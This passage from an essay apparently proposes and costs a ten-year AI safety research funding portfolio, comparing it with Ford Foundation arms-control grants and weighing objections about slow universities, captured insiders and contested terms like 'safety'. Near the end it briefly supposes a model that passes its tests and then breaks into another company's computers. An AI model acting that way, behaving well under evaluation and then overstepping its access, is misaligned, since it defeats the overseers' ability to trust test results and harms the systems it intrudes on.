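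The portfolio sets aside $60 million for scholars who think the main approach is wrong. Some want governments to stop the development of the most powerful systems, and others think talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is already doing. A separate panel should choose the grantees, and the officers who run the rest of the program should have no say in appointing it. The six main centers ought to teach these scholars' work or respond to it. If none of the centers is doing either after five years, the funder will have paid for a separate field that the main one ignores.

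A public register of outside ties is the cheapest item. Every grantee would list employers, consulting fees, shares and free computing from the previous five years. Benjamin Wilson learned of Bethe's and Garwin's contracts with weapons makers decades later, and he told the Harvard Gazette that it may take a future historian to understand today's arrangements. He also has a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential insiders. Two staff members and a yearly audit of a tenth of the entries would cost about $400,000 a year, or $4 million over ten years. If the auditors find serious omissions in more than one entry out of 20, readers are probably trusting the register more than they should.

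Access to company evidence costs much more. The funder would negotiate standing agreements that let approved researchers study test results, incident reports and unreleased models in secure rooms, rather than wait for an invitation after each accident. A company could remove details that would help an attacker, but it couldn't block a finding for being embarrassing. Twelve staff at $300,000 each, $3 million of computing and $1.4 million for rooms and lawyers come to $8 million a year, or $80 million over ten years. The companies may refuse, since nothing in this plan obliges them to agree. If only one has signed after three years, or if companies have delayed more than a tenth of the resulting papers, the funder should close the program and spend the remaining money on studying released models.

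The last item is a response to Cornell's unpaid supplement, which went unnoticed for about five years. Each university would put its $3 million for a post into a trust before the funder released its $5 million. An independent trustee would check the accounts every year, at a cost of $500,000. If the law allowed it, the trustee could move the endowment to another university after two missed payments.

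A $25 million reserve would protect grantees from the opposite problem, a patron who runs out of money. It could fund the six centers and the fellows for a little over a year, and it brings the cost of continuity to $30 million. The trustee would have failed if a missed payment went unreported for more than a year.

### The total, beside Ford's

| Item | Cost over ten years | Nearest Ford sum, in 2026 dollars |
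|---|---|---|
| Endowed posts | $60 million | $4.4 million, Harvard, 1958 |
| Core grants to centers | $120 million | $33 million, several universities, 1973 |
| Two seminars | $16 million | No separate grant known |
| Fellowships | $72 million | Partly within the 1973 sum |
| American-Chinese exchanges | $25 million | SADS, amount unconfirmed |
| Rival approaches | $60 million | About $3 million, Michigan's conflict center, 1960s |
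| Register of outside ties | $4 million | None |
| Access to company evidence | $80 million | None |
| Enforceable continuity | $30 million | None |
| Administration and evaluation | $33 million | Not comparable |
| **Total** | **$500 million** | |

Ford's grants with confirmed amounts from 1948 to 1965 total about $810 million in 2026 dollars, but most of that went to area studies and general international programs. The grants most clearly tied to security (RAND, the Council on Foreign Relations, the CFIA's half of the 1958 grant and the Institute for Strategic Studies) total about $44 million. The 1973 appropriation adds $33 million, Harvard's 1977 endowment $22 million and Cornell's $2.5 million. Together, these security grants come to roughly $100 million over thirty years, excluding SADS and the other grants whose amounts are uncertain.

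So the portfolio costs about five times as much as Ford's known spending on the field, in a third of the time. The real gap is smaller, because university costs have risen faster than other prices. Just over a third of the total, $174 million, is for things Ford left out. At $50 million a year, the portfolio is less than 5 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

A funder with only $50 million should drop the endowed posts, the centers, the company agreements and the reserve. It could still pay for one seminar ($8 million), the register ($4 million), 60 fellows ($14.4 million), a smaller exchange ($10 million) and $12 million of rival research, with $1.6 million left for administration. Rockefeller's $3,000 conference in 1954 suggests that small sums can matter. Access is harder to get on a small budget, since a company has little reason to negotiate with a funder that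 can afford only one lawyer.

### Slow universities

Many people who expect powerful AI soon would object that universities can't move fast enough. Harvard opened the CFIA four years after it was first proposed, and Berkeley took eight years to start spending its Ford grant. If the important decisions about AI all come before 2030, a professor who arrives in 2028 may have time to teach one class of doctoral students, none of whom will have finished their degrees by then.

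That would waste most of the $60 million (12 percent of the budget) for endowed posts. The other items can start sooner. Harvard's program had 11 fellows in the first year of Ford's 1973 funding, and a seminar needs only a room and people to invite. Zaremba says that societies took decades to make electricity safe and will have only years for AI, which is a reason to hurry. But he also calls resilience to AI's risks a permanent discipline, and such a discipline will need teachers.

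Coefficient Giving has the best answer to the objection, even though it is in more of a hurry than anyone. It says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main constraint is staff time. It also thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if powerful AI takes much longer to arrive. A funder in that position can approve grants in 12 days and still run short of people to fund, a shortage the arms controllers also had by the early 1970s.

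### Captured insiders

The seminars and the company agreements both depend on insiders, whom Matias distrusts. After reading Wilson's history, he concluded that one should ask how people got their inside knowledge and who benefits from their claims. He is wary even of whistleblowers, since the role sometimes lets people keep profiting from an industry they mildly criticize. He would prefer stable, middle-class jobs for independent evaluators in government, universities, nonprofits and auditing firms, like those that already exist in medicine and car safety. He admits that this is also an argument about money.

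OpenAI argued for close work with laboratories when it gave to the Alignment Project. It said that the companies building advanced models are uniquely placed to do research that needs those models and very large computers, but that outside teams remain essential because they can explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. OpenAI benefits if people think it is indispensable. But the factual part of its claim is plausible, because a scholar who sees a model only after its release can't know what the company saw, fixed or ignored beforehand. Zaremba, an insider, also wants independent institutions to evaluate models. He and Matias would probably disagree about whether the OpenAI Foundation should pay for them.

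Having someone other than the company pay the experts it gives access to would meet part of the objection. Redwood's investigation comes close to this, since OpenAI supplied the evidence while Coefficient Giving was a major supporter of Redwood. But OpenAI chose the investigators, which standing agreements would prevent. The register would also make it easier to compare experts who have company ties with equally qualified experts who don't. If both groups reach the same conclusions, the ties matter less than Matias fears.

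Neither measure would catch an engineer who goes easy on a company because she hopes to work there next year. The funder could bar fellows who see company secrets from joining an AI developer for two years after they leave, and pay them during the second year if they can't find other suitable work. Barring all fellows would be a worse compromise, because the funder would lose some of the best applicants and the companies would lose employees who understood their critics.

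### The wrong concepts

Matias also thinks that insiders can steer a debate by defining its main words. In his reading of Wilson, they did this with "stability" in the debate over nuclear weapons, and they may do the same with "safety" or "alignment" in AI. Patrons already use "security" differently. Humanity AI's announcement explains it with driverless cars and automated loan decisions, while for Coefficient Giving it includes preventing the theft of files that contain a trained model. Two scholars could each win a grant for "AI security" and work on unrelated problems, and whichever patron spent more would gradually decide what the word meant.

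Nuclear scholars have seen a patron do this directly. In 2015, Judith Reppy of Cornell and her colleague Catherine Kelleher applied to the MacArthur Foundation to continue a project on nuclear disarmament. By their account, the staff told them to change the focus to "nuclear stability at low numbers." More than half a century after Schelling's first papers on surprise attack, funding still depended on adopting "stability," his side's term.

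But a funder can't avoid the problem by waiting, because the companies will keep defining the words. Matias's alternative isn't neutral either. He distrusts experts who direct attention to speculative harms and away from what people can see for themselves. In 1958 nobody had seen a war between two countries with hydrogen bombs, but it was still worth studying how to prevent one. A funder who supported only research on visible harm would have paid for studies of radioactive fallout and left the study of surprise attack to the Air Force.

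Making the concepts easier to challenge is more useful. A center that calls a system "safe" should have to say in advance what evidence would make it withdraw that claim, such as a model passing its tests and then breaking into another company's computers. The panel for rival approaches could pay other scholars to look for that evidence. In the fifth year, the funder should ask a dozen people it has turned down to review its list of subjects, and pay them properly.
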